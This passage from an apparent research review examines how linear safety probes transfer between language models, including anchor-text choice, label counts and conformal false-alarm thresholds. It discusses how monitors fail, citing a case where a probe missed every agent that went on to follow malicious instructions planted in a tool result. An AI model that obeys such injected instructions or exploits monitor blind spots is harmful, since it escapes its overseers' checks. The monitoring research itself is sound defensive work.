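Changing the penalty doesn't reliably solve this. A small penalty causes less shrinkage, but with few anchors the map then fits accidental correlations between the models. A very large penalty makes the factors nearly proportional to e, so the first direction gets nine times the weight of the second. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* notes that ridge regression then approaches the matrix from which Procrustes takes its rotation, but doesn't set the singular values to 1 as Procrustes does.

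The activations of real models are also not perfectly correlated. Even without a penalty, regression multiplies each component in this example by the correlation between the two models' activations along that direction. Alpman and Altun found that this correlation tends to be lower in directions with less variance, with a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.59 between correlation and variance. More anchors would make the estimates of these low correlations more accurate but would not raise the correlations themselves, so some of the shrinkage would remain even with unlimited text.

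In their measurements, real ridge maps shrank some directions much more than others. They ordered the directions of the anchor activations by variance and divided them into quarters. With 20,000 SQuAD sentences, the top quarter held 97.3% of the variance. Ridge regression multiplied components in that quarter by about 0.88 and those in the bottom quarter by about 0.12. Although the lower three quarters held little of the variance, they contained 19.6% of the squared length of the native TruthfulQA probe and 39.6% of that of the native MATH-500 probe.

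With 20,000 anchors, the ridge regression probes pointed further from the native probes than the Procrustes ones did, with an average cosine of 0.086 compared with 0.434. This gap overstates the practical effect. When the number of anchors rose from 600 to 20,000, the cosine under ridge regression fell from 0.123 to 0.086, but the AUROC in the same run rose from 0.848 to 0.871.

The ratio of class separation to spread is more direct evidence. It was 1.96 for ridge regression and 2.17 for Procrustes, and AUROC ranks the two methods in the same order. Compared with kernel ridge regression using 20,000 anchors, Procrustes had a clearly higher ratio on only two of the four tasks. Shrinkage is therefore a convincing explanation for ridge regression but a less certain one for the nonlinear maps.

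### What the anchor texts are about

A map may represent the concept's directions poorly because neutral text hardly varies along them. If so, anchors that vary more along those directions should help. Alpman and Altun tested this by replacing the SQuAD sentences with other unlabelled texts. One set was a balanced mixture of prose, code, dialogue and text in ten languages other than English. Another came from the same kind of source as each test set but did not overlap with the test prompts.

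These are the AUROCs of mean-difference probes under Procrustes maps:

| Anchor texts | Average of four tasks | Prompt injection (xTRam1 to deepset) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 SQuAD sentences | 0.878 | 0.781 |
| 5,000 SQuAD sentences | 0.888 | 0.849 |
| 600 mixed texts | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| 5,000 mixed texts | 0.889 | 0.883 |
| Up to 600 texts from the target domain | 0.902 | 0.914 |

The figures for 600 SQuAD sentences differ slightly from those in the scaling test because they come from a separate run.

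The mixture hardly changed the four-task average, but it greatly improved the transfer of the prompt injection probe. For logistic regression probes, it raised the AUROC on this task from 0.835 to 0.944, about the same as the native probe. The 600 mixed texts also did better than the 20,000 SQuAD sentences in the scaling test, which gave 0.870. Adding more mixed texts didn't improve the result further, so on this task the variety of the texts mattered more than their number.

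Tests with a single kind of text suggest that the gain on prompt injection came more from dialogue and multilingual text than from code. There, 600 code samples gave an AUROC of 0.792, while dialogue gave 0.884 and multilingual text 0.899. On TruthfulQA, dialogue alone lowered the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.778, whereas the mixture gave 0.810. A mixture is therefore a safer choice when one map is used for several probes.

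The size of the gain on prompt injection is uncertain because the test set has only 116 prompts. When Alpman and Altun resampled both the models and the prompts, the 95% interval for the improvement ran from 0.003 to 0.208.

Anchor texts from the target domain raised the average AUROC across the four tasks to 0.902, compared with 0.891 for 20,000 SQuAD sentences. Most of this gain came from TruthfulQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.857. The anchors for that task were question-answer pairs in the same template as the test examples, so part of the improvement may come from matching the format rather than the subject. On MATH-500, which has 108 test problems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from no change.

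Collecting target-domain texts is easier than labelling them, because an organisation may already have unlabelled user requests. But each domain then needs its own map, while a single map fitted on mixed text can transfer every probe. Alpman and Altun tested at most 600 target-domain anchor texts and 5,000 mixed ones, and did not test specialised domains such as law or biomedicine.

Transfer improved when the anchors came from the target domain, which makes it more plausible that Bakker and Louizos got favourable results partly because they took their anchors from the task itself.

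### Predicting the probe's score directly

A simpler method, score distillation, doesn't try to match the two activation spaces at all:

1. Run the anchor texts through the source model and record the source probe's score for each text.
2. Run the same texts through the target model and record its activations.
3. Use ridge regression to predict the scores from the target's activations.

The regression weights are the transferred probe. With the same penalty, they equal the direction obtained by fitting a full ridge map and applying it to the probe, as the previous section's formula shows. The only difference is that distillation allows a separate penalty for each probe.

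It also has the same weakness when the anchors vary little along the concept's direction. On those texts, most of the variation in the source probe's scores reflects other things, and the regression mainly learns to predict that. The comparison with Procrustes fits this account:

| Anchor texts (up to 600) | Procrustes | Score distillation |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD sentences | 0.878 | 0.850 |
| Mixed texts | 0.880 | 0.867 |
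| Target domain | 0.902 | 0.903 |

These are four-task averages for mean-difference probes. Distillation trailed Procrustes when the anchors were general text and tied with it when they came from the target domain. For logistic regression probes with target-domain anchors, distillation scored slightly higher than Procrustes, with 0.910 versus 0.899 on the four tasks and 0.972 versus 0.956 on prompt injection. Resampling the models could produce differences as large as these.

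Distillation has to be repeated for every probe, whereas one Procrustes map can transfer them all. But distillation needs only one number per anchor text from the source model, the probe's score, so a vendor could supply the scores without sharing the model's activations or the probe itself.

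## How transfer accuracy changes with the number of labelled prompts

On the tasks tested so far, transferred mean-difference probes are about as accurate with 50 labelled prompts as with several hundred. Probes that adjust for within-class variance are less predictable, and extra prompts sometimes make them transfer worse.

### From 50 prompts to the full training set

Alpman and Altun trained source probes on random subsets of each training set, using five subsets for each size, and transferred them between all 30 pairs of models with 600 anchor texts. For logistic regression, they chose the penalty afresh for each subset by cross-validation on the source model, which means fitting the probe on part of the subset and testing it on the rest. The table gives the median AUROC over the pairs:

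| Test set (full n) | Fitting rule | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf (300) | Mean difference | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| | Tuned logistic | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.976 |
| XSTest (200) | Mean difference | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| | Tuned logistic | 0.935 | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| TruthfulQA (300) | Mean difference | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.805 |
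| | Tuned logistic | 0.782 | 0.781 | 0.779 | 0.799 |
| MATH-500 (108) | Mean difference | 0.763 | 0.773 | – | 0.771 |
| | Tuned logistic | 0.680 | 0.667 | – | 0.684 |

The mean-difference probes gained less than 0.01 in transfer accuracy on every task, even where the full set of labelled prompts was six times larger. On TruthfulQA, the transferred probe had room to improve but stayed below the native mean-difference probe, which reaches about 0.87.

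This is because most of the sampling noise in the mean-difference probe is gone by 50 prompts. The probe's formula and the split-half cosines reported earlier imply that a direction computed from 50 prompts has a cosine with the true mean difference of about 0.88 on MATH-500 and 0.93 to 0.97 on the other three datasets. Using the full sets raises these values to about 0.94 on MATH-500 and 0.99 on the others.

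As the number of prompts increased, the mean difference's advantage over logistic regression did not clearly shrink on any of the four tasks, and on XSTest it grew by about 0.04. Before running the test, Alpman and Altun had predicted that the mean difference would lose its advantage, since more data should make the logistic probe more reliable.

### When more prompts make transfer worse

To find out why the prediction failed, Alpman and Altun examined a probe with light shrinkage (γ = 0.1, on the scale where γ = 1 gives the mean difference). They trained it on 30 to 300 TruthfulQA prompts:

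| Labelled prompts (n) | Native AUROC, γ = 0.1 | Transferred AUROC, γ = 0.1 | Retention | Transferred AUROC, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.826 | 0.719 | 68% | 0.797 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.714 | 66% | 0.801 |
| 100 | 0.851 | 0.680 | 50% | 0.805 |
| 200 | 0.873 | 0.657 | 42% | 0.806 |
| 300 | 0.889 | 0.625 | 31% | 0.806 |

The native probe improved with each increase in the number of labelled prompts, while the transferred probe got worse. Alpman and Altun attribute the decline to the larger training sets, which let the probe exploit directions specific to the source model. Sampling noise can't be the cause, because it falls as the number of prompts rises.

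The covariance adjustment may explain this. It reduces the probe's weight on directions in which prompts with the same label vary, but only if that variation appears in the training set. It can detect variation in at most 28 directions with 30 prompts, and at most 298 with 300. A larger training set therefore shifts more of the probe's weight towards directions with little variance. These directions can be very informative within one model but, as described earlier, they correspond less well between models.

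As a two-dimensional example, suppose the source model's within-class standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, and the class means differ by 1.5 in the first direction and 0.2 in the second. The mean difference relies almost entirely on the first direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. Fisher's discriminant weights the two directions by 1.5 and 20, so it also uses the second and reaches 0.96.

Now suppose that in the target model, the classes differ by the same amount in the first direction but not at all in the second, while the standard deviations are unchanged. The mean-difference probe still scores 0.86, but Fisher's discriminant falls to 0.74 because its large weight on the second direction adds only noise. So a training set large enough to reveal the second direction improves the native probe but worsens the transferred one.

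The TruthfulQA result is exploratory. Alpman and Altun did not register a prediction for it, and it covers one dataset at one level of shrinkage. A more direct test of the explanation would track, for several concepts, how the probe's weight moves between directions as the training set grows.

The fall in the XSTest row of the first table seems to have a different cause. Those probes were trained on JBB-Behaviors and tested on XSTest. When Alpman and Altun trained and tested logistic probes on the same model, AUROC on XSTest also fell, from 0.979 with 50 prompts to 0.958 with 200. It fell in all six models, while the AUROC of the mean difference stayed at 0.980.

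With more JBB prompts, cross-validation selected a weaker penalty, which worked well on other JBB prompts but not on XSTest. More than half of the transferred probe's decline may therefore not come from moving between models. In both cases, tuning on data from the source poorly predicts performance elsewhere, and Alpman and Altun advise against using it to choose the penalty for a probe that will be transferred.

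### Separating sampling noise from mismatch

A transferred probe can point in a different direction from the native one because there are too few labelled prompts, because the anchors limit the map, or because the models represent the concept differently. Adding labelled prompts reduces only the sampling noise, so how much it helps depends on how much of the difference that noise explains.

Alpman and Altun measured this by splitting each training set in half and training a probe on each half in both models. Call the source model's directions A₁ and A₂, the target model's B₁ and B₂, and the Procrustes map R. Let c_A be the cosine between A₁ and A₂, and c_B the cosine between B₁ and B₂. The cosine corrected for sampling noise is

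ρ = ½ [cos(RA₁, B₂) + cos(RA₂, B₁)] / √(c_A c_B)

The numerator compares probes trained on opposite halves of the data, because probes trained on the same prompts would share those prompts' accidental features and look more alike than they should.

The denominator corrects for noise. As shown earlier, the cosine between two independent estimates is the square of each one's cosine with the true direction, which is the direction that unlimited prompts would give. A₁ therefore has a cosine of about √c_A with its true direction, and B₂ has a cosine of about √c_B with its own, so noise multiplies the measured cosine by about √c_A × √c_B. If the two halves have a cosine of 0.81 in both models and the true directions have a cosine of 0.50, the measured value is about 0.405. Dividing it by 0.81 recovers 0.50. Charles Spearman introduced this correction in 1904 for correlations between noisy measurements.

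Alpman and Altun then divided ρ by the highest cosine that 600 anchors allow. They call the result m, and it would be 1 if the two models' directions matched perfectly apart from sampling noise and the anchor limit. For mean-difference probes on the first 12 model pairs, the factors were:

| Task | Split-half cosine | Highest cosine the anchors allow | Remaining match (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.974 | 0.895 | 0.625 |
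| XSTest | 0.974 | 0.841 | 0.506 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.948 | 0.817 | 0.371 |
| MATH-500 | 0.781 | 0.696 | 0.209 |

Multiplying the three factors gives the expected cosine between the transferred and native probes. For MATH-500, this is 0.11 with 54 prompts per half. Using all 108 prompts should raise the split-half factor to about 0.88 and the expected cosine to 0.13, which agrees with the value of about 0.13 that Alpman and Altun report. Unlimited labelled prompts would raise the expected cosine only to 0.15. On the other three tasks, they would raise it by less than 0.01 over the full training sets.

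The last factor, m, probably includes some error from the map as well as real differences between the models. Increasing the number of anchors from 600 to 20,000 raised the average cosine by about half, but removing the limit in the table's third column would raise it by only about a quarter. The additional anchors must therefore also have improved the map within the directions it already covered.

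With 20,000 anchors, correcting for sampling noise would reduce the typical angle of 64 degrees by only about one degree, so nearly all of that angle comes from differences that the rotation doesn't remove.

The mismatch can also depend on the layer. For TruthfulQA, m fell from 0.37 at 60% depth to 0.15 at 50% depth, while the split-half cosine stayed above 0.9. This fits the large drop in transferred AUROC at 50% depth, which more labelled prompts would have done little to prevent.

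Sampling noise affects lightly shrunk probes much more than the mean difference. At γ = 0.3, probes trained on two halves of the same dataset, in the same model, were almost at right angles, with a split-half cosine of only 0.08 to 0.18. The mean difference had a split-half cosine of 0.78 to 0.97. Lightly shrunk probes could still detect the concept well, with a native AUROC of about 0.97 on hh-rlhf at both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5.

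The correction is also less reliable for these probes, because dividing by 0.08 multiplies measurement error by about twelve. For MATH-500 at γ = 0.3, the 95% interval for m runs from −0.07 to 0.21. Even the more precise estimates don't show a single reason why the mean difference transfers better. On TruthfulQA, m was higher for the mean difference than at γ = 0.3 in both the first 12 model pairs and the 18 added later. On hh-rlhf, it was higher in the first 12 pairs (0.63 against 0.48) but lower in the later 18 (0.46 against 0.58).

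Experiments by Bakker and Louizos also suggest that differences between models can matter more than the number of prompts. The three trivia datasets they used, TruthfulQA, MMLU and SciQ, had similar numbers of training prompts. On two-option questions, transfer lowered the average AUROC by 0.166 for TruthfulQA, but by no more than 0.003 for MMLU and SciQ.

### Where a shortage of labels does hurt

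Fifty prompts are enough for these mean-difference probes, but much smaller sets can be a serious limitation. Alpman and Altun trained native probes on 4 to 64 labelled examples, with 20 random draws for each size. For each size they took the better of a mean-difference and a logistic probe:

| Test set | 4 labels | 8 labels | 16 labels | 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
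| hh-rlhf | 0.950 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.817 | 0.881 |
| MATH-500 | 0.615 | 0.673 | 0.724 | 0.780 |

Four labelled prompts are almost enough to train a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but on MATH-500 a probe trained on four prompts barely beats guessing. The formula for the mean-difference probe ranks the datasets in the same order. With four prompts, the probe's cosine with the true direction should be about 0.77 for JBB-Behaviors (the training set for XSTest), 0.71 for hh-rlhf, 0.57 for TruthfulQA and 0.46 for MATH-500. The classes in the harmfulness datasets are much further apart relative to the variation within each class.

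Public datasets may make probes seem to need fewer labels than they would in practice. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that probes on some public safety datasets get close to their maximum AUROC with only 32 labels. In many of these datasets, the words alone reveal the label.

To remove such clues, Wu and Wei built six datasets of up to a million examples. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For instance, a true statement says that someone served in the United States Army, and its false counterpart says that they served in the United States Marine Corps.

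They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels and measured the error, defined as 1 − AUROC. For judging truth with Qwen2.5 models, the error roughly followed

error = E + (0.5 − E) × B / (B + n√P)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, E is the lowest error a model of that size can reach, and B is a fitted constant of about 3,400. With no labels the error is 0.5, which is guessing, and with unlimited labels it is E. The probe has covered half of that distance when n = B/√P, or about 1,300 labels for a model with 7 billion parameters. When Wu and Wei fitted this number separately for each model, it ranged from 8,200 labels at 0.5 billion parameters to 240 at 72 billion. Larger models also had a lower minimum error, so their best probes were more accurate: AUROC with a million labels rose from 0.82 to 0.94 over the same range.

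These numbers are for a large probe that reads every layer at every token. Probes that read only the last token, like most in the transfer experiments, approached their best AUROC with fewer labels, although they improved more gradually. The formula is also approximate, typically off by 0.03 for Qwen2.5. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that 50 prompts are always enough. Wu and Wei did not transfer their probes, but a source probe that is still far from its best at 300 prompts would probably transfer better if it were trained on more.

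The balance between positive and negative examples matters too. If the training set has n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the expected squared error of the mean difference is

tr Σ × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

Adding negatives to a balanced set can at most halve the squared error. This helps when there are only five positives, but with 100 the error is already so small that AUROC would hardly change.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that extra negative examples helped probes detect spam and dishonest answers mainly when there were few positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the average gains were 0.000 and 0.007.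 These averages cover the five best of several probe types, not all of them linear. Larger models also tended to need fewer positive examples, in line with Wu and Wei's results, though the trend wasn't perfectly consistent.

Another way to cope with few labels is to make the concept easier to read from the activation. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) added a question after each text, such as whether the text contains violence, and read the activation at the end of the question. They tested probes for harassment, violence, false answers and sentiment on a version of GPT-4o. Probes with the question were generally more accurate than plain last-token probes, especially when there were few training examples, though plain probes improved strongly with more data. The question requires extra computation for every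 text, and they did not test whether such probes transfer between models.

### How many target labels a transferred probe is worth

Alpman and Altun also used the native curves to estimate how many target labels it would take for a native probe to match the transferred probe's AUROC, interpolating between the label counts they had tested. On TruthfulQA, for example, the transferred probe's AUROC of 0.802 lies between the native values for 8 and 16 labels, and they estimated that a native probe would match it with about 13.

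They report two sets of estimates from separate runs, which differ noticeably:

| Test set | One source model | Average of several sources |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | At most 4, or 6 | 6 or 11 |
| TruthfulQA | 13 or 21 | 18 or 27 |
| hh-rlhf | 19 or 28 | More than 64 |
| MATH-500 | 53 or 57 | More than 64 |

The estimated number of equivalent labels is sensitive to small differences in AUROC because the native probes' curves can be almost flat. On hh-rlhf, native AUROC rises by only 0.006 between 16 and 64 labels, so a difference of 0.001 in the transferred probe's AUROC changes the estimate by about a quarter. A high estimate also doesn't necessarily mean that transfer works well. The transferred probe for MATH-500 is equivalent to more than 50 labels partly because native probes learn this concept slowly.

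Lee and Kondor found a much higher value for toxicity and sentiment. They transferred probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to two other models and compared them with new probes trained on 25 or 500 target labels:

| Target and concept | Transferred, no target labels | Transferred, adapted with 25 labels | New probe, 25 labels | New probe, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, toxicity | 0.952 | 0.906 | 0.705 | 0.896 |
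| Qwen-2.5-3B, sentiment | 0.966 | 0.952 | 0.780 | 0.958 |
| Mistral-7B, toxicity | 0.926 | 0.877 | 0.685 | 0.912 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.846 | 0.975 |

The transferred probe beat the one trained on 500 labels in three of the four cases and came within 0.003 in the other. Alpman and Altun's single-source estimates are far lower, ranging from at most 4 labels to 57, and several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

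Only about 7.5% of the toxicity examples are toxic, so a sample of 500 contains about 38 positives and a sample of 25 contains about two. By the formula for unequal classes, a mean-difference probe would do as well with about 140 balanced examples as with these 500. Lee and Kondor used logistic regression, which is also affected by the shortage of positives, though the exact number would differ.

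The transferred probes also started with more data, since the full toxicity training set has about 5,000 labels, ten times as many as the largest new probe used. Lee and Kondor aligned the models with about 21,000 different texts, some from the same kinds of source as the test examples. Alpman and Altun used 600 sentences about Wikipedia topics for these estimates. Their native baseline was also harder to beat because it used the better of two fitting rules at each size.

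The number of equivalent labels therefore depends on the concept, how often it occurs, the amount of source data and the quality of the map. Alpman and Altun's single-source estimates are a better guide when the target examples are balanced and the anchors are general text. Lee and Kondor's result is more relevant when positive examples are rare and there is plenty of unlabelled text from the right domain, but it covers only two concepts.

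### When to label afresh

A team that still has the original prompts can usually train a native probe on them instead of transferring one, as explained in the first section. The choice is harder when the prompts are missing or private, because the team must then either transfer a probe or label new examples.

For a single concept with balanced examples, a small number of labels is often enough to beat transfer. On TruthfulQA, a native probe with 64 labels reached 0.881, compared with 0.802 for transfer from one source. Even when Alpman and Altun combined several sources with 20,000 anchors, transfer reached only 0.837. On the xTRam1 prompt injection dataset, transfer already reached 0.990, but 16 target labels were enough to reach 0.995.

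Transfer saves more labelling when positive texts are rare. If 7.5% of texts are positive, finding 32 positives by labelling texts at random takes about 430 labels. Native probes also need a separate labelled set for each concept, whereas one Procrustes map can transfer all the probes. For concepts such as harmful requests, where transferred and native probes perform almost equally well, labelling would bring little benefit.

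Probes trained on few labels also vary more from sample to sample, which the averages don't show. In Lee and Kondor's tests, the AUROC of probes trained on 25 labels had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.09 between samples, compared with at most about 0.02 for 500 labels. A team that labels 25 examples gets only one sample, which may be an unlucky one, and has few examples left to test the probe.

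When the concept is the target model's own behaviour, the old labels may be wrong for the target, so even the original prompts need new labels.

Combining transfer with a few target labels has worked less well than expected. Alpman and Altun trained logistic probes on the target with a penalty for moving away from the transferred direction, which they averaged over several sources. They had decided in advance to call the method helpful if, with at most 16 labels, it beat both the native and the transferred probe by at least 0.01 on three of the four tasks. It achieved that margin only on TruthfulQA, where it scored 0.834 with 16 labels, compared with 0.817 for the native probe and 0.822 for the transferred one.

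Adjusting the transferred probe with 4 or 8 labels made it worse in seven of eight comparisons. On MATH-500, 4 labels lowered its AUROC from 0.781 to 0.751. Lee and Kondor's adaptation with 25 labels also lowered AUROC in all four of their cases. A few target labels are probably better used to check whether the transferred probe works than to adjust it. With 64 labels, the adjusted probe reached 0.793 on MATH-500, slightly above both alternatives, but on TruthfulQA it was no better than a native probe.

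## Setting the threshold on the target model

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts. To classify them, the probe also needs a threshold, which sets where in the ranking the decision boundary falls. Transferring the probe can preserve the ranking but leave the threshold in the wrong place.

In the graph-paper example, the probe scored the two harmful requests 11 and 12 and the two harmless ones 1 and 2, and its threshold was 6.5. If every score is 6 higher on the target model, the harmful requests score 17 and 18 and the harmless ones 7 and 8. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe now flags all four requests, so its false-alarm rate (the share of benign prompts it flags) rises from 0% to 100%. If every score were 6 lower instead, the probe would flag nothing, and its recall (the share of harmful prompts it flags) would be zero.

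Smaller offsets also change the error rates. Suppose benign scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and unsafe scores have the same distribution but with a mean 3 higher. A threshold 1.64 above the benign mean gives 5% false alarms and 91% recall. If every score rises by 1, the same threshold gives 26% false alarms and 99% recall. If every score falls by 1, it gives 0.4% false alarms and 64% recall. The AUROC is 0.98 in all three cases.

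### How a map shifts the scores

The transfer rule corrects the old threshold for the average offset between the two models, estimated from the anchor texts. This correction suits texts that resemble the anchors. If the anchors are sentences about Wikipedia topics and the new prompts are user requests, the map may make a similar error on every request, shifting all their scores by a similar amount. Such errors are plausible because Sadeghi and Becker's maps predicted activations much less accurately on their concept texts than on neutral sentences.

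The scale of the scores can also change. A Procrustes map preserves lengths, so it doesn't correct for differences in activation size between models. The within-class variances Sadeghi and Becker measured imply that typical deviations are more than 600 times larger in Gemma than in Llama. A threshold from Llama would be useless in Gemma without rescaling the activations first, although rescaling wouldn't change the AUROC.

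The simplest remedy is to replace the old threshold with one set from the transferred probe's scores on the target model. This requires a calibration set of prompts known to be benign, but no unsafe examples.

### Benign prompts from the wrong dataset

Alpman and Altun tested this remedy on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. They set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on benign prompts from another dataset, xTRam1. At that threshold, the transferred mean-difference probe wrongly flagged 31% of the safe XSTest prompts.

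The native mean-difference probe gave 27% without any map between models, so most of the error came from the change of dataset. If benign scores were Gaussian with the same spread in both datasets, these rates would put safe XSTest prompts about 1.0 standard deviation above benign xTRam1 prompts on the native probe, and about 1.1 above on the transferred one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also found that thresholds do not carry over between datasets.

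The transferred probe did rank the XSTest prompts well. When Alpman and Altun used the labels to choose thresholds that caught between 50% and 90% of the unsafe prompts, the false alarm rate ranged from 0.2% to 9.8%. So a much better threshold than the one from xTRam1 existed, but finding it this way required labelled unsafe prompts.

They then calibrated the threshold on safe prompts from XSTest itself. They split the 250 prompts at random into two halves of 125, set the threshold on one half and measured false alarms on the other, and repeated this 100 times for each of the 30 model pairs. The median false-alarm rate was 5.0%, exactly the target, but the rate varied widely between splits and was above 10% in about one in twenty.

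### The conformal rule

A median close to the target is not evidence of the probe's quality. Suppose someone scores 19 benign prompts and sets the threshold at the highest score. If a twentieth benign prompt comes from the same source, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new prompt therefore has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the score measures.

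This argument assumes that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but prompts from two different datasets generally aren't, which is why the threshold from xTRam1 failed.

The conformal rule extends the argument to any number of benign prompts m and any target rate α. It sorts the m scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position

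k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The probe flags a new prompt if its score is above the threshold. For a benign prompt, the chance of this is (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), which is at most α. Tied scores can only lower it.

With 125 benign prompts and a 5% target, k is 120, so the threshold is the sixth-highest score and the expected false-alarm rate is 6/126, or 4.8%. If k is greater than the number of benign prompts, the rule gives no usable threshold. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 benign prompts, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

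For their main results, Alpman and Altun used the ordinary 95th percentile, which is slightly less strict than the conformal rule. Under the conformal rule, the transferred mean-difference probe had a median false-alarm rate of 4.0%, and its recall fell from 81.1% to 79.3%. The choice mattered much more at a 1% target, where the conformal threshold is the highest of the 125 scores. Recall was 47.7% with that threshold and 69.9% with the ordinary percentile, which had a median false-alarm rate of 1.3%.

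Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds even when the score is uninformative. A random score would flag about 5% of both benign and unsafe prompts. In their example with a toxicity classifier, the same rule flagged 70% of toxic comments at a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

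Since any score can meet the false-alarm target, recall is what separates good probes from bad ones. These are Alpman and Altun's results on XSTest with a 5% target and the ordinary percentile:

| Probe | Median false-alarm rate | 95th percentile over splits | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native mean difference | 4.8% | 10.0% | 86.0% |
| Native tuned logistic | 5.0% | 10.4% | 80.5% |
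| Transferred mean difference | 5.0% | 10.2% | 81.1% |
| Transferred tuned logistic | 5.3% | 10.4% | 50.7% |
| Transferred angles to shared texts, one layer | 5.3% | 10.9% | 17.7% |

The false-alarm rates are almost identical, while recall ranges from 18% to 86%. Transfer reduced the mean-difference probe's recall by about 5 percentage points and the logistic probe's by about 30. The logistic probe's recall also varied more across model pairs, with the middle half ranging from 29% to 63%, compared with 78% to 85% for the mean-difference probe. A reimplementation of Bakker and Louizos's all-layer method caught 6% of unsafe prompts with a logistic probe and 41% with a mean-difference probe.

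AUROC makes these gaps look smaller. The transferred mean-difference probe has an AUROC of 0.967 on XSTest and the logistic one 0.901. If the scores in both classes were Gaussian with equal spread, recall at 5% false alarms would be

recall = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.64)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This gives 83% for the mean difference and 57% for the logistic probe, close to the measured 81% and 51%. A difference of 0.066 in AUROC thus corresponds to a difference of roughly 30 points in recall.

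The formula can also be badly wrong, because recall at a low false-alarm rate depends on the few highest-scoring benign prompts, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs of positive and benign prompts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives an extreme example. A monitor used the activations of an AI agent that had just received a tool result containing malicious instructions to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Its AUROC over individual attempts was 0.92, but at a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe.

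This is partly because Gao counted false alarms per case, and each case had up to ten attempts. If a probe has a 5% chance of flagging each benign attempt independently, it has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in ten attempts. To keep the rate per case at 5%, the threshold has to be set using the highest benign score in each calibration case, which makes the threshold much stricter. The same applies to a chat monitor that checks every message but must limit false alarms per conversation.

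Gao also tested a probe that predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Training it to do well at low false-alarm rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% target false-alarm rate its recall rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory and used test data Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt at a 5% target reduced recall from 72% to 57%. Still, choosing between probes by AUROC alone can select the worse one for a particular threshold.

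### How many benign prompts the threshold needs

If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, the rate measured on m independent benign prompts has a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / m)

This is 3.1 percentage points with 50 prompts, 1.9 with 125 and 0.7 with 1,000. Halving it requires four times as many prompts.

A threshold set from m prompts inherits a similar error. The conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but a team has only one set and keeps its threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the long-run rate that results when scores have no ties. For false alarms, it is a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (m + 1)α rounded down. At a 5% target this gives:

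| Benign prompts (m) | Standard error of a measured 5% rate | Average long-run rate | Middle 90% of long-run rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 points | 3.9% | 0.7% to 9.1% |
| 125 | 1.9 points | 4.8% | 2.1% to 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 5.0% | 3.9% to 6.2% |

With 125 prompts, the long-run rate would exceed 8.2% in only one calibration set in twenty, but Alpman and Altun measured rates above 10% that often. Their rates varied more mainly because they also measured each one on just 125 prompts, which adds a second sampling error of about the same size. Together the two errors have a standard deviation of about 1.95 × √2 = 2.8 points, which accounts for most of the observed spread. A team that checks its threshold on a small test set will see the same extra variation.

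Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) reached a similar recommendation for phishing and spam email classifiers. When they targeted a false-alarm rate of 1%, a fine-tuned BERT model averaged 0.6% at every calibration size they tried. The rate's standard deviation between calibration sets fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 legitimate emails to 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000.

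A team that cannot risk an unlucky calibration set can use a stricter rule. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops guarantees that hold with a chosen probability for the particular calibration set in use. Gao applies this to a single threshold, choosing the lowest one that keeps the long-run false-alarm rate within the target with 95% confidence.

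At a 5% target, this rule needs at least 59 independent benign prompts. With m prompts, the chance that none is among the highest-scoring 5% of all benign prompts is 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. With 125 prompts, the stricter threshold is the third-highest score instead of the sixth-highest, and the average false-alarm rate falls to 2.4%. The extra confidence therefore reduces recall somewhat. With 1,000 prompts, the average rate is about 3.9%, so less recall is lost.

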